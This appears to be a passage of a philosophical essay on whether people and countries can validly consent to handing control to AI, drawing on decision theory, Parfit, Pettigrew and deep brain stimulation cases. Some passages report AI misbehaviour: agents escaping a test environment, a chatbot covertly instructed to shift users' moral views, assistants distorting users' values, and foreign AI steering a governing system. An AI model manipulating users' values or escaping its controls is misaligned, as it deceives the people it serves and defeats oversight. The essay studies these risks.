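The main difficulty is that aspiration explains gradual changes much better than sudden ones. Someone who must decide tonight whether to become a vampire has no time to aspire to it first. Aspiration also requires some idea, however faint, of what is good about the new life. An aspiring wine lover can at least see that sensible people care about wine, and she can spend time with them while she learns, but a person facing a different choice may have no such idea.

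The woman in the handover could aspire to be less anxious about money, or to do work that she finds worthwhile. But an aspirant changes largely through her own efforts, and she notices when her first idea was wrong and corrects it. If the system makes all the decisions, she may become calmer about money, but only because she no longer has to deal with it. Advice would suit her aspiration better, because she would still have to practise making decisions.

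A society can arguably aspire too. People leaving a dictatorship may want to live in a democracy before they know what it is like to lose an election peacefully. They learn democracy by practicing it, and they teach it in schools. But some citizens will want the new life and others will dread it, so they need a way to keep arguing about whether the country is becoming what they hoped for, and to change course if it isn't. A national handover to AI would take away much of their ability to change course. So a country might rationally aspire to use AI wisely in government, but this would be a reason to keep the final say while it learned.

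### Committing oneself

Sometimes a person has weighed everything and her reasons still don't favour either option. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks she can then add a reason by committing herself to one of them. Suppose a graduate could happily become a teacher or a nurse, and no further fact would settle it. If she commits to nursing, her commitment strengthens the reasons she already had for it and makes it the right choice for her. The decision itself changes her, before she starts work. So she doesn't need to know what nursing will be like, and the choice is her own.

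Many philosophers doubt that anyone can create or strengthen a reason just by willing it, since that seems to make rationality too easy. Chang limits this power to cases where a person's other reasons have run out. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire may still have reasons she doesn't know about. Eternity might be dreadful for her, in which case she would have a decisive reason to refuse that she couldn't see, and committing herself to being a vampire wouldn't remove it.

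The same is true of the personal handover. The woman might commit herself to making the arrangement work, which could help if her main problem was dithering, but not if the system was bad at running her career. A person also has to keep up a commitment, as a nurse does when she goes back after a terrible week, and the woman would have few decisions left through which to do that.

Chang's account relies on one person's will, so it doesn't fully apply when a country commits itself by majority vote. A constitution or treaty can bind the state legally, and citizens may come to see the commitment as part of who they are. But the people who voted no haven't willed the handover, so they have gained no new reason to want it, even if they have a duty to accept the vote.

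### Small steps with a way back

Ullmann-Margalit compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. Decision theory suits medium-sized decisions, where you can compare the options. Small decisions don't need it. As Oxford University Press (2021) explains in a blog post about her work, nobody should deliberate over which of several identical boxes of corn flakes to take off the shelf. Decision theory fails for big decisions, which can't be undone and change the person comparing the options.

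She suggests that people who can't find the best option in a big decision still try to be reasonable, by making the change less sudden and keeping a way back, rather than just picking as if they were buying cereal. A couple who are unsure about marriage might live together first, so that they can learn more about what they are choosing and stop if it goes badly.

One problem with small trials is that some changes, such as having a child, can't be made in part. A trial may also differ from the real thing because it can be reversed. Couples who live together before marrying, for example, may behave differently because they know either of them can leave fairly easily. And a series of steps, each sensible in itself, may lead people to a handover of control they never chose.

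Still, this advice applies to AI better than the other proposals do. The woman could let the system manage a small part of her savings for six months, then decide whether to let it choose her insurance. A government could let a system set one city's parks budget for a year, after which control would return to the council. These trials would also produce the reports that the first voters lack. The government would learn less about defence this way, because an AI system that commands an army well in peacetime may behave quite differently in a war.

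### When the list of outcomes is incomplete

The methods so far mostly assume that people at least know what might happen. Paul and Quiggin's *Real World Problems* (2018) considers how people should deliberate, from their own point of view, when they only partly grasp the facts and may not know every possible outcome. Roy and Zeckhauser, in *Ignorance*, point out that decision theory requires a value for each possible outcome, and people can't value an outcome they can't identify.

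Suppose an official compares handing national government to an AI system with keeping ministers in charge. At first she lists two outcomes, that the system will govern well or badly. Years later, somebody discovers that foreign AI systems can learn to steer it, a possibility nobody had considered.

| | Governs well | Governs badly | Foreign systems steer it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
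| Chance, first list | 0.70 | 0.30 | not listed | |
| Chance, later list | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | |
| Value of handing over | 50 | −20 | −100 | 29 at first, 16.1 later |
| Value of keeping ministers | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 both times |

The official did the arithmetic correctly both times, but the handover comes out ahead, 29 to 20, on the first list and behind, 16.1 to 20, on the later one.

She could have known that her list was probably incomplete. Paul and Quiggin call this "awareness of unawareness" in an essay on university education. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest that people who have it should add a column for "something else". They think transformative choices are themselves cases of unawareness. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness she had never considered, in which she can still function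 reasonably well, or find that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys other people's company.

They admit that their main argument for this is that they can't find a better account of what Paul's chooser lacks. Their account doesn't quite fit Dracula's offer, where the chooser knows the outcome but not its value. But it probably fits much of parenthood, and it certainly fits the official.

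The official still has to give the "something else" column a value. Steele and Stefánsson propose that she imagine someone exactly like herself who is aware of more possibilities, estimate how that person might score the column, and take the average. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her better-informed self would score it at −10, a 30 per cent chance of 5, and a 20 per cent chance of −60. The average is

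0.5 × (−10) + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × (−60) = −15.5

If she gives "something else" a 10 per cent chance, the handover is worth about 24.6 and is still the better choice. It would be the worse choice only if the column averaged less than −61.

The result depends on where those guesses come from. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at surprises in similar past decisions. Someone changing careers might remember that earlier surprises were sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad. In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) are more cautious, and treat the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for people who may face unfavourable surprises. In other work, they apply something like Murphy's law to environmental decisions, assuming that the unexpected is always bad.

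It is hard to say which past surprises are similar to those AI might bring. If the official thinks of the handover as a budget reform, she will expect mild surprises. If she thinks of the AI agents that escaped their test environment at OpenAI, her estimate might easily fall below −61. She faces Moss's problem again, except that she has to choose a group of decisions instead of a group of people.

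Steele and Stefánsson also concede that their rule may seldom apply. It tells a person to trust a future self who is more aware, provided that nothing else about her has changed for the worse. Ceding control to AI might change what people want as well as what they know. Steele and Stefánsson reply that a person can limit her deference to possible future selves who are more enlightened, but she would need some way to tell an enlightened self from one that is merely different.

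Anthony DiGiovanni goes further and argues that when we try to benefit everyone over the long run, we understand the distant consequences too coarsely to compare our options at all. A common reply is that people who act on their best guesses do better than people who treat the options as incomparable. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) examines this reply with simulated agents. The reply is plausible where people can learn from one decision and do better on the next, but a country that irreversibly hands over control gets only one attempt.

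The University of Queensland project aims to build resilience into decision theory itself. For the official, this might mean choosing an arrangement that would let the country cope with outcomes she had left off her list. Suppose the country could take back control as soon as anyone noticed the foreign interference, so that this outcome was worth −30 instead of −100. The handover would then be worth 23.1 and would be the better choice after all. The official could have recognized the value of being able to take back control without foreseeing the interference.

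### Foolish choices and valid consent

Even if all these methods failed, the woman could still give valid consent, as Jacobs's die-roller did. The same can hold for a lasting change to someone's body. If a sober man insists on having his football club's badge tattooed on his forehead after being warned that he may regret it, the tattooist doesn't assault him by doing it. In English law, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody counts as unable to make a decision merely because the decision is unwise.

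If only rational people could consent, someone would have to check their reasoning first, and the checker would gain much of the control that consent is supposed to give the person choosing. The woman can consent even if she has no rational way to compare the life ahead with the one she has, just as people can consent to marriage.

Irrationality can be a warning sign, though. If she signs because she believes that the system can never lose money, she has misunderstood an important fact. If she signs in a panic after a call from her bank, she may not be deciding freely. In these cases the misunderstanding or the pressure could invalidate her consent, rather than the poor reasoning itself. A company that notices poor reasoning should find out what is behind it before accepting her signature. Even when her permission is valid, an irrational choice may still prevent informed consent from serving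 its values function.

Citizens may also vote foolishly, and their ballots still count. But a trustee who invests someone else's savings needs good reasons as well as the authority to invest, unlike a person who gambles with her own. A government deciding whether to hand national control to AI is more like the trustee, because it would be risking the livelihoods of people who voted no and of children who couldn't vote. It would owe them a decision that was at least reasonable, even if it had won the vote.

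## Whether the values before or after the change should decide

Even with good evidence about an unfamiliar life, a person may not know how to judge how good it would be for her, because living it may change what she cares about. The woman in the personal handover might dislike the idea today and love the arrangement in ten years. Both opinions would be sincere, but she has to choose before she has formed the later one.

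### The young Russian

The best-known example of this conflict is in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973). Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should "think that I cease to exist".

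His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. We normally think that a person can release us from a promise we made to him. But the wife may feel that she made hers to the young man she married, and that the cynical, middle-aged man cannot release her from it. Parfit distinguishes her case from one in which someone asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. Addiction clouds the smoker's judgement when he begs for one, whereas the older Russian is thinking clearly and wants different things.

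Parfit explains the wife's reaction by comparing people to nations. Nobody believes there is a deep fact about whether England survived the Norman Conquest. Only some things continued, and historians can call the result one nation or two. He thinks a person's survival is also a matter of degree, and depends on how strongly memory, character and intention connect one part of a life with another.

This idea can also weaken the earlier self. Parfit finds it plausible that someone who makes a promise binds only her present self, so that a much-changed later self might not have to keep it. If the same is true of consent, and the handover changes the woman enough, the person living under it will be someone who in this sense never signed. That is another reason to think that her consent has to continue. (The wife is still bound, because the promise in question is hers.)

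Suppose the woman copies the Russian and asks her brother to cancel the contract after five years, even if she then says she is happy. He would be in a harder position than the wife, who only has to refuse to sign. If his sister is content and thinking clearly, he would have to overrule a competent adult about her own life. Her earlier request gives him good reason to argue with her, and perhaps to press for a month's break from the system, but hardly to cancel the contract himself.

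### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew proposes a way to count the values held both before and after the change. He had spent years unsure whether to adopt a child, partly because he expected parenthood to change what he valued. He treats a person as a "corporate entity" made up of selves at different times. The present self is its chief executive and makes the decision using her own beliefs about what will happen. But she scores each possible life by taking a weighted average of the ratings her different selves would give it.

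Suppose the woman now rates ceding control at 2 and keeping it at 6. If she cedes, her later self will rate that life at 9. If she keeps control, her later self will rate that life at 6, as she does now. Let *w* be the weight of her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − *w*. Ceding is then worth

2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

and keeping control is worth 6 whatever the weights are. Ceding wins only if 9 − 7*w* is more than 6, which means that *w* must be below 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If the two selves count equally, ceding scores 5.5 and she should keep control.

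The answer depends almost entirely on how much weight she gives her later selves, and treating them equally can mean more than one thing. If she expects to live another thirty years and counts each year as a separate self, equal weights would leave her present self with only 1/31 of the total, and the result would strongly favor ceding control. The result would favor keeping control only if she gave each later self less than about 1/22 of the weight she gives her present self.

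Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that we may give later selves less weight the more their values differ from our present ones. He reaches this view by considering someone under an oppressive regime who can either campaign for modest reforms or train herself to love the regime. If all her selves counted equally and she could learn to love it enough, she would have to stop campaigning, which Pettigrew finds intolerable. He would also let us ignore selves with impermissible values, but he wants the discount for milder cases too, such as people who abandon their values because others are easier to satisfy.

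The discount matters a great deal when a system can influence what its users want. Suppose the system could make the woman's later self adore her life and rate it at 30. Without a discount, ceding control would be the better choice whenever her present self's weight was below 6/7, so the more the system changed her, the stronger the case for ceding would look. On Pettigrew's view, her later self should get less weight the further her enthusiasm is from anything the woman now feels.

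But this protects her only if she keeps measuring change from her original values. Suppose she reviews the arrangement every January. Her values shift only a little between reviews, so each year she gives next year's self nearly full weight. After twenty reviews, she may have approved a life that she would have given almost no weight when she signed. She could guard against this by writing down at the start what she wants and why, and rereading it each January before she decides.

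### A stranger's ratings

Paul objects that Pettigrew's averaging treats a person's future selves as third parties. It closely resembles the methods that groups use to combine their members' preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. But a woman who saves for her old age doesn't usually think she is giving money to someone else. According to Paul, transformative choices are a problem precisely because the later self feels like someone else, so a method that accepts this hasn't solved the problem.

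Pettigrew can answer that the selves all belong to one lasting person, much as a university stays the same institution while its members change. That may be enough for a theory of rational choice, but it leaves a problem about consent. If the later self is like another person, the woman can't consent to give up control over that person's money and health, however good the average looks. If she is the same person, she can consent, but it isn't obvious why values she doesn't yet hold should outweigh the ones she has. The philosopher Chan makes a related point about Pascal's Wager, the argument that an unbeliever should try to believe in God for the sake of eternal happiness. If faith would turn the unbeliever into a different person, that person's happiness may not benefit him.

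Paul also objects that the woman's 2 and her later self's 9 can be combined only if both selves use the same scale, just as a Celsius reading can't be averaged with a Fahrenheit one without converting one of them. Suppose life under the system has made her more generous with high marks, so that her later 9 means what 5.5 means to her now. Ceding then loses however she weights the two ratings, because both 2 and 5.5 are below 6.

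Pettigrew rejects setting the scale by giving everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. His example is a man who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each new horror becomes the man's 0 and raises everything else, so on this scale he would value a lemon ice cream more just because he had thought of something worse.

Pettigrew's own solution relies on comparing differences. Suppose the woman used to prefer a life with an interesting job to an otherwise identical life with a dull one. After the handover, she might judge that her rating of life under the system has risen by as much as her old ratings of those two lives differed. Two judgements of this kind, about different outcomes, are enough to put her old and new ratings on one scale. These judgements don't require superhuman abilities, but only someone who has been through the change can make them from memory. The woman who is deciding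 has to guess them or rely on earlier customers, whose memories of what they used to care about may have changed too.

### Being glad afterwards

Instead of doing the arithmetic, many people would ask whether she will be glad she did it. Elizabeth Harman has examined when this is a good way to reason. It seems fine for someone deciding whether to go for a run. Pettigrew contrasts this with a case like Harman's, in which Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. Almost everyone thinks she should wait, even though she knows that if she conceives now she will be glad she did, because she will love that particular child and wouldn't swap it for any other.

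Harman's explanation is that people can reasonably become attached to what they have, even when something else would have been better. Pettigrew rejects reasoning from future gladness even for the run. He argues that it ignores what the person wants now and relies on the wrong comparison. In being glad, Deborah would be comparing her actual child, whom she already loves, with a child she never had. He thinks she should instead compare how highly she would value her life if she conceived now with how highly she would value it if she waited. She would value both lives equally, so her present preference for waiting breaks the tie.

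The woman could be in a similar position. She may be glad if she cedes control, but equally glad that she never signed if she keeps it. In that case, she couldn't use her future gladness to decide between them.

Regret is also weaker evidence of a bad choice than it seems. In another of Pettigrew's examples, you choose between two pills, each of which comes with a dessert. One makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with the sorbet. The other makes you hate both, chocolate slightly less, and it comes with the chocolate. The first option is clearly better, even though you would wish you had the chocolate instead. Similarly, a woman who misses her old independence may still have chosen well.

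Later approval may be evidence that the choice was wise, but it can't supply permission that was missing at the time. If the company had enrolled her without asking and she was delighted ten years later, she might forgive it and could agree to continue, but the company would still have wronged her when it enrolled her.

### When the system has shaped the approval

The company's contented customers may be no more reliable as witnesses than Paul's vampires. Pettigrew reports that Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar worry about nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding anything. A common test of a nudge is whether people approve of it afterwards, but they worried that people may approve only because the nudge changed their values. Doctors face the same puzzle when a patient's values change under brain stimulation and she asks them to leave it on.

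Approval is good evidence only if people would be less likely to give it when things had gone badly. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the arrangement suits people like her, by the standards she holds now. If 95 per cent of customers approve when it suits them and only 20 per cent when it doesn't, one contented customer should raise her estimate to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83 per cent

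But if the system can also win over 90 per cent of the people it doesn't suit, hearing from the same contented customer should raise her estimate only to about 51 per cent. Asking a thousand more customers wouldn't help much if she can't tell how often the system makes people content even when it doesn't suit them.

Approval can still count when an outside influence helped produce it. Parents, teachers and therapists all change what people value, and nobody dismisses an adult's love of music because her mother made her practise. Her approval counts for more if she met people who disagreed and had a real chance to decide otherwise, and for less if her teacher profited from it. A piano teacher has a financial interest in his pupil's enjoyment, but he doesn't control which other teachers she meets or what she reads about them. A system that runs the woman's career and finances might have much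 more control over whom she meets and what she reads.

The woman could test her approval by spending several months away from the system and learning how it had influenced her. If she still approved, her approval would be stronger evidence. It would be weaker evidence if it faded once she understood where it came from, or if the system had arranged her life so that she could never spare those months.

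### How much people change, and how little they expect to

The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study in 2013 of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personalities, values and tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of 30-year-olds with the reports of 40-year-olds. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little from then on. In a smaller test, people would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see a band now that had been their favourite ten years ago.

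Most of the comparisons are between different people, and some of the gap may come from people remembering more change than actually occurred. The researchers checked their personality results against a survey that had followed the same people for about ten years, but that check didn't cover values.

If the finding holds for values, the woman should distrust the assumption that her later self would still rate keeping control at 6. She will change even if she turns the company down, though she will probably notice only the change that the company is selling. If she would come to rate keeping control at 8, it would be worth 8 − 2*w*, and ceding would beat it only if *w*, her present self's weight, is below 1/5 instead of 3/7. If she would come to rate it at 4, the limit would rise to 5/9.

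AI systems can cause some of this change quickly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job. Each person then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with another that avoided moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency on acts the person had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts rated below 5. Forty-seven of the participants came back about two weeks later.

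| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| No moral discussion (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shifts lasted, and according to the paper's summary they grew stronger. The effect sizes did grow, but ratings two weeks later didn't differ significantly from those just after the conversation. The chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. The control average wouldn't reveal this drift, because it combines high and low ratings, which would drift in opposite directions. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

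They also infer that people didn't notice the influence, because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her and like it just as much. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoers was small and inconsistent. The experiment makes it credible that a system instructed to change particular moral judgements can do so durably. It doesn't show that an ordinary assistant does this, or that anyone's deeper values changed.

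### What users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to sort the conversations, so that nobody had to read them, and looked for ones that might distort a user's picture of reality, replace their value judgements with Claude's, or lead them to hand over decisions that ought to express their values.

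Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. But moderate or severe risks of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked what to say to a partner, sent the assistant's words unchanged, and came back for the next message. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

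Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users approved of interactions with a moderate or severe risk more often than average. Approval fell well below average when there were signs that the assistant had actually led users into actions or value judgements that weren't their own, but stayed above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

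The method partly explains this pattern, because one of the main signs that someone had acted against her values was that she said she regretted it, and people who say that are unlikely to press thumbs up. The result about false beliefs is more informative, because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain. The ratings also cover only single conversations with one company's product, and users who rate them may not be typical.

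The researchers found no case in the 1.5 million conversations where the assistant had demonstrably replaced a user's value judgements with its own. They don't treat this as reassuring, because they could detect such a change only if the user recognized it and said so in the same conversation. A user whose values had been thoroughly changed by an assistant would judge the change by her new values and might see nothing wrong. So the woman's provider couldn't rely on a lack of complaints to show that its system had left her values alone.

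Developers have often trained AI systems partly on what users or paid raters prefer, which could reward a system for making people dependent on it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 360 invented conversations. They generated up to 32 replies to each and picked the ones that a standard model of human preferences scored highest. This didn't raise or lower the share of disempowering replies by much.

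### Alignment with values that move

Researchers on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to act on human values, have begun to treat changing values as a separate problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is unclear what aligning a system with someone's preferences would mean once those preferences change. The paper proposes aligning a general assistant with the standards of a good assistant, and having the people it affects negotiate those standards.

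This offers a way to criticize a system without first deciding whether the woman's earlier or later values are right. A human assistant who tried to change his employer's tastes to make her easier to please would be behaving badly, even if she ended up pleased. But the standards for an assistant don't quite fit a system with the final say, whose role is closer to a guardian's. Guardians sometimes have to refuse what a person currently wants, so the conflict between her earlier and later values comes back.

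A paper from Google DeepMind studies the opposite danger, that an assistant might hold people to values they would otherwise have outgrown. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate people whose assistants keep a running estimate of what they value. Each person's values move towards whatever suits her changing circumstances, at a rate *l*. The assistant's influence, *a*, pulls them back towards its estimate, which catches up with her at a rate *r*. If circumstances change steadily, her values end up behind them by

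(*a* + *r*) / (*r* × *l*)

steps' worth of change. With the paper's standard settings of 0.1 for *a*, 0.1 for *r* and 0.05 for *l*, she is 40 steps behind. With no influence from the assistant she would be 20 behind, and with an influence of 0.5 she would be 120 behind. If the assistant also learned about her five times faster, the lag would fall back to 40.

The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is only 10 steps at the standard learning rate, however strongly the assistant influences her. It therefore seems to understand her, and she keeps trusting it while both of them fall behind her circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

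These results describe equations rather than people, and the equations assume that some set of values suits the circumstances best. By that measure, the young Russian does well to become a contented landowner. The paper allows for this when it says that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. It also cites Pettigrew in arguing against freezing people's values, but he sometimes recommends something close to that. In one of his examples, Pettigrew thinks Fernando should irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity, even though Fernando knows that by retirement he will want to leave the money to his children.

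The woman might therefore want a system that lets some of her values develop and protects others, such as her loyalty to her family or her wish to be able to leave. She would have to say in advance which are which, because otherwise the system would decide which changes in her counted as growth.

### Citizens who grow up under the system

In the national handover, many citizens of 2070 will be different people from today's voters, so Paul's objection to treating later selves as third parties doesn't apply to them. Pettigrew's discount doesn't apply either. Perhaps a woman may count her later self for less because their values differ, but voters can't count their grandchildren for less for that reason.

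This seems to favour the handover. If today's citizens rate it at 2 and every later generation would rate it at 9, later generations will eventually outnumber today's citizens, and their ratings will outweigh today's. But those generations would have grown up with no elected minister in charge of the budget and attended schools that the system funded. If the country had kept control, its later citizens might have been equally attached to elections.

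A government that wants to respect later citizens can make sure that they learn how the country was governed before the handover and hear from people who want to reverse it. Predicting their approval isn't a way to respect them, since they may come to approve of whichever choice the government makes. Their approval would mean more if a vote against the handover would actually end it and if they could compare the two systems, for example because some cities had kept human control of their own budgets.

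## What brain-implant patients show about consenting to a changed self

Patients with brain implants are the nearest real cases of people who agree to a technology that may change who they are. They usually want a steadier hand or fewer seizures, but an implant can also affect their mood, their impulsiveness and how they see themselves. Some patients can compare life with and without such a change, because a doctor can switch off the implant for an afternoon. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a device under the skin of the chest, which sends a current through them. Doctors use DBS mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain and passes them to a computer, for example to let a paralysed person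 move a cursor or to warn someone with epilepsy before a seizure.

### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

The Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004). Three years after he began deep brain stimulation, it made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement came back, but he could no longer get out of bed. They found no setting that avoided both problems. He could live in a nursing home, clear-headed but bedridden, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself.

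The doctors had to decide whether to ask him with the stimulation on or off. They judged him competent with it off, so they asked him then. He chose to have the stimulation and enter the ward, and he was admitted under a legal commitment, in line with his wishes.

The doctors relied on competence, so they didn't have to decide which state was the real him. The philosopher Kraemer suggested he may have felt more authentic when stimulated, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out that this is speculation, because it isn't based on anything the patient said. He may simply have hated being bedridden.

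The four-step argument against consent hardly applies to him. He had already lived with the stimulation, so if he remembered the mania accurately, he knew what he was choosing. But he was choosing a state in which he could no longer give or withdraw consent. Someone who thinks consent must be ongoing would want his doctors to turn the stimulation down occasionally and ask again, although each time he would be stuck in bed until they turned it back up. The case suggests that a person can sometimes validly choose to lose the power to decide. It would have been cruel to keep him bedridden just to protect his competence. Still, both his options were terrible, and the people who took over his care were doctors and nurses with duties towards him.

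### Two competent answers

The Dutch doctors' solution works only if the patient is competent in one state but not the other. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, imagine a harder case. Ruth has DBS for Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. She can have a simpler operation that makes her more comfortable but leaves the cancer in place, or a more difficult one intended to remove it. The stimulation lowers her mood, so with the device on, she finds the more difficult operation too risky. With the device off, she feels more confident about it. She understands her options equally well in both states and would count as competent under English law in both.

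Ruth's doctors could follow the choice she makes in her usual state, her earliest choice, or her latest. Meier and D'Sa find problems with each. For example, her usual state may not stay usual if her illness gets worse and she needs stronger stimulation. The doctors could also write down her reasons word for word in one state and show them to her in the other. This might help her understand both choices, but she would have to read the notes with the device either on or off, so she could never judge from a neutral position. Pettigrew's weighted average of different selves would give an answer only after somebody had chosen the weights.

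The last suggestion is to change the options until Ruth picks the same one in both states. This isn't always possible, and doctors could go too far and leave her only one real option. But when it works, nobody has to rank her two states. A company could try something similar with the personal handover. Perhaps her present and later selves disagree about the full arrangement, but both would be content for the system to run her investments and leave her career alone.

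Meier and D'Sa don't say which approach is best, because they think the answer depends on unsettled questions about what a self is. They add that a competent patient may refuse to have her device switched at all.

Switching off the implant also doesn't fully restore the earlier person. The electrodes leave scars, and Meier and D'Sa warn that changes which are reversible at first may become permanent after long stimulation. They think doctors should tell patients about this possibility. In *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues report that some OCD patients whom DBS hadn't helped felt worse when it was turned off than they had before treatment.

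### Adrian, his wife and Janet

For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues asked the same 18 OCD patients whether DBS had changed them as people. Other treatments had failed all of them, and some had been considering suicide. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself. Some who said they were completely different and some who said they hadn't changed at all both meant that the illness had been hiding who they were. The researchers concluded that most patients had changed how they behaved, while their values and outlook on life had stayed much the same.

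If that is right, many of these patients fit only part of Paul's definition of a transformative experience, because they became bolder, blunter and more interested in the news, but what they cared about did not change much.

One patient, whom the researchers call Adrian, changed within minutes of the device being switched on. He lost about 95 per cent of his compulsions. He used to listen mainly to the Rolling Stones and the Beatles, but after the operation he started listening to Johnny Cash. He thinks he is now the man he would have been if he hadn't developed OCD at 13. His wife is glad he suffers less, but feels that "This is not the man I married". He talks to strangers in shops and doesn't notice when he is annoying people. When the doctors tried other settings, his compulsions came straight back.

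Neither of them can settle the disagreement. Adrian is judging the change while the device stimulates his brain. His wife presumably never knew him as an adult without OCD, and she has to live with the result. Relatives are useful witnesses because the device isn't stimulating their brains, but they aren't neutral.

Janet's case shows that a person can dislike a change and still regard it as her own. She has lost friends since the operation because she speaks her mind, and she cares less about other people, which she regrets. Yet she believes that this is who she really is, and that OCD had made her adjust too much to others. If a company asked its customers only whether they were satisfied, it would not learn whether they regarded the changes in themselves as their own.

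A patient's verdict on the treatment may also be a product of it. De Haan and colleagues compare this to drunkenness, since drunk people seldom think being drunk is a problem. But the woman who felt less herself said so while the device was on, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed. When DBS made her want sex far more often, she felt as if someone else were standing next to her. Her doctors changed the settings, and she felt like herself again.

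These interviews can show what kinds of change occur, but not how often. The researchers chose patients for variety, and chose some because a therapist said they were good at describing their experiences. The patients had also received behavioural therapy, and the researchers did not compare them with people who had recovered in some other way.

### Goals that move after surgery

Kubu, Frazier and colleagues (2018), in *Patients' shifting goals for deep brain stimulation and informed consent*, measured changes in patients' goals more systematically. Before surgery, 52 people with Parkinson's disease ranked the symptoms they most wanted to improve and the things they most wanted to be able to do. Three months after surgery, 81 per cent ranked their symptoms in a different order, and 77 per cent ranked their other goals in a different order.

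When a symptom improved, it tended to drop down the list, which explains much of the change in the symptom rankings. The rankings of other goals also changed, but those changes were unrelated to how much the patients had improved. Kubu and colleagues take this to suggest that DBS doesn't affect the goals that reflect people's core values.

That conclusion seems too strong. Three quarters of the patients did reorder those goals, which may be an important change even if improvement didn't cause it. But people who rank a list twice, three months apart, may well rank it differently without any surgery, and the study doesn't show how much these patients' rankings would have changed anyway.

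A later study involving some of the same researchers examined change more directly. For *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues had Parkinson's patients name the three characteristics they most feared losing, such as their humour or kindness. The patients and their care partners (usually spouses) rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery and again 6 and 12 months after. Of the 49 patients who finished the study, 23 rated at least one of these characteristics markedly higher at 6 months, and 4 rated at least one markedly lower. The care partners' figures were 21 and 4.

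The partners' agreement makes it less likely that the treatment merely made patients think well of themselves. But the study tracked only what patients feared losing, so someone who stayed as funny as ever and also became reckless with money could still have excellent ratings.

### How common is personality change?

Researchers disagree sharply about whether deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes patients' identity or personality. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles and described the debate as a bubble. They found that many ethicists wrote about such changes, but very few studies of patients supported them.

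Snoek, de Haan and colleagues reply in *On the significance of the identity debate in DBS* that the review gives very little evidence of a bubble, and mainly shows how hard it is to do research in a field spread over several disciplines. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) argue in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* that ethicists should fit their claims to the evidence, which would deflate the bubble without bursting it. *It's Not Just Counting that Counts* (2021) objects that the review focuses on how often these changes happen and leaves out other important questions about them.

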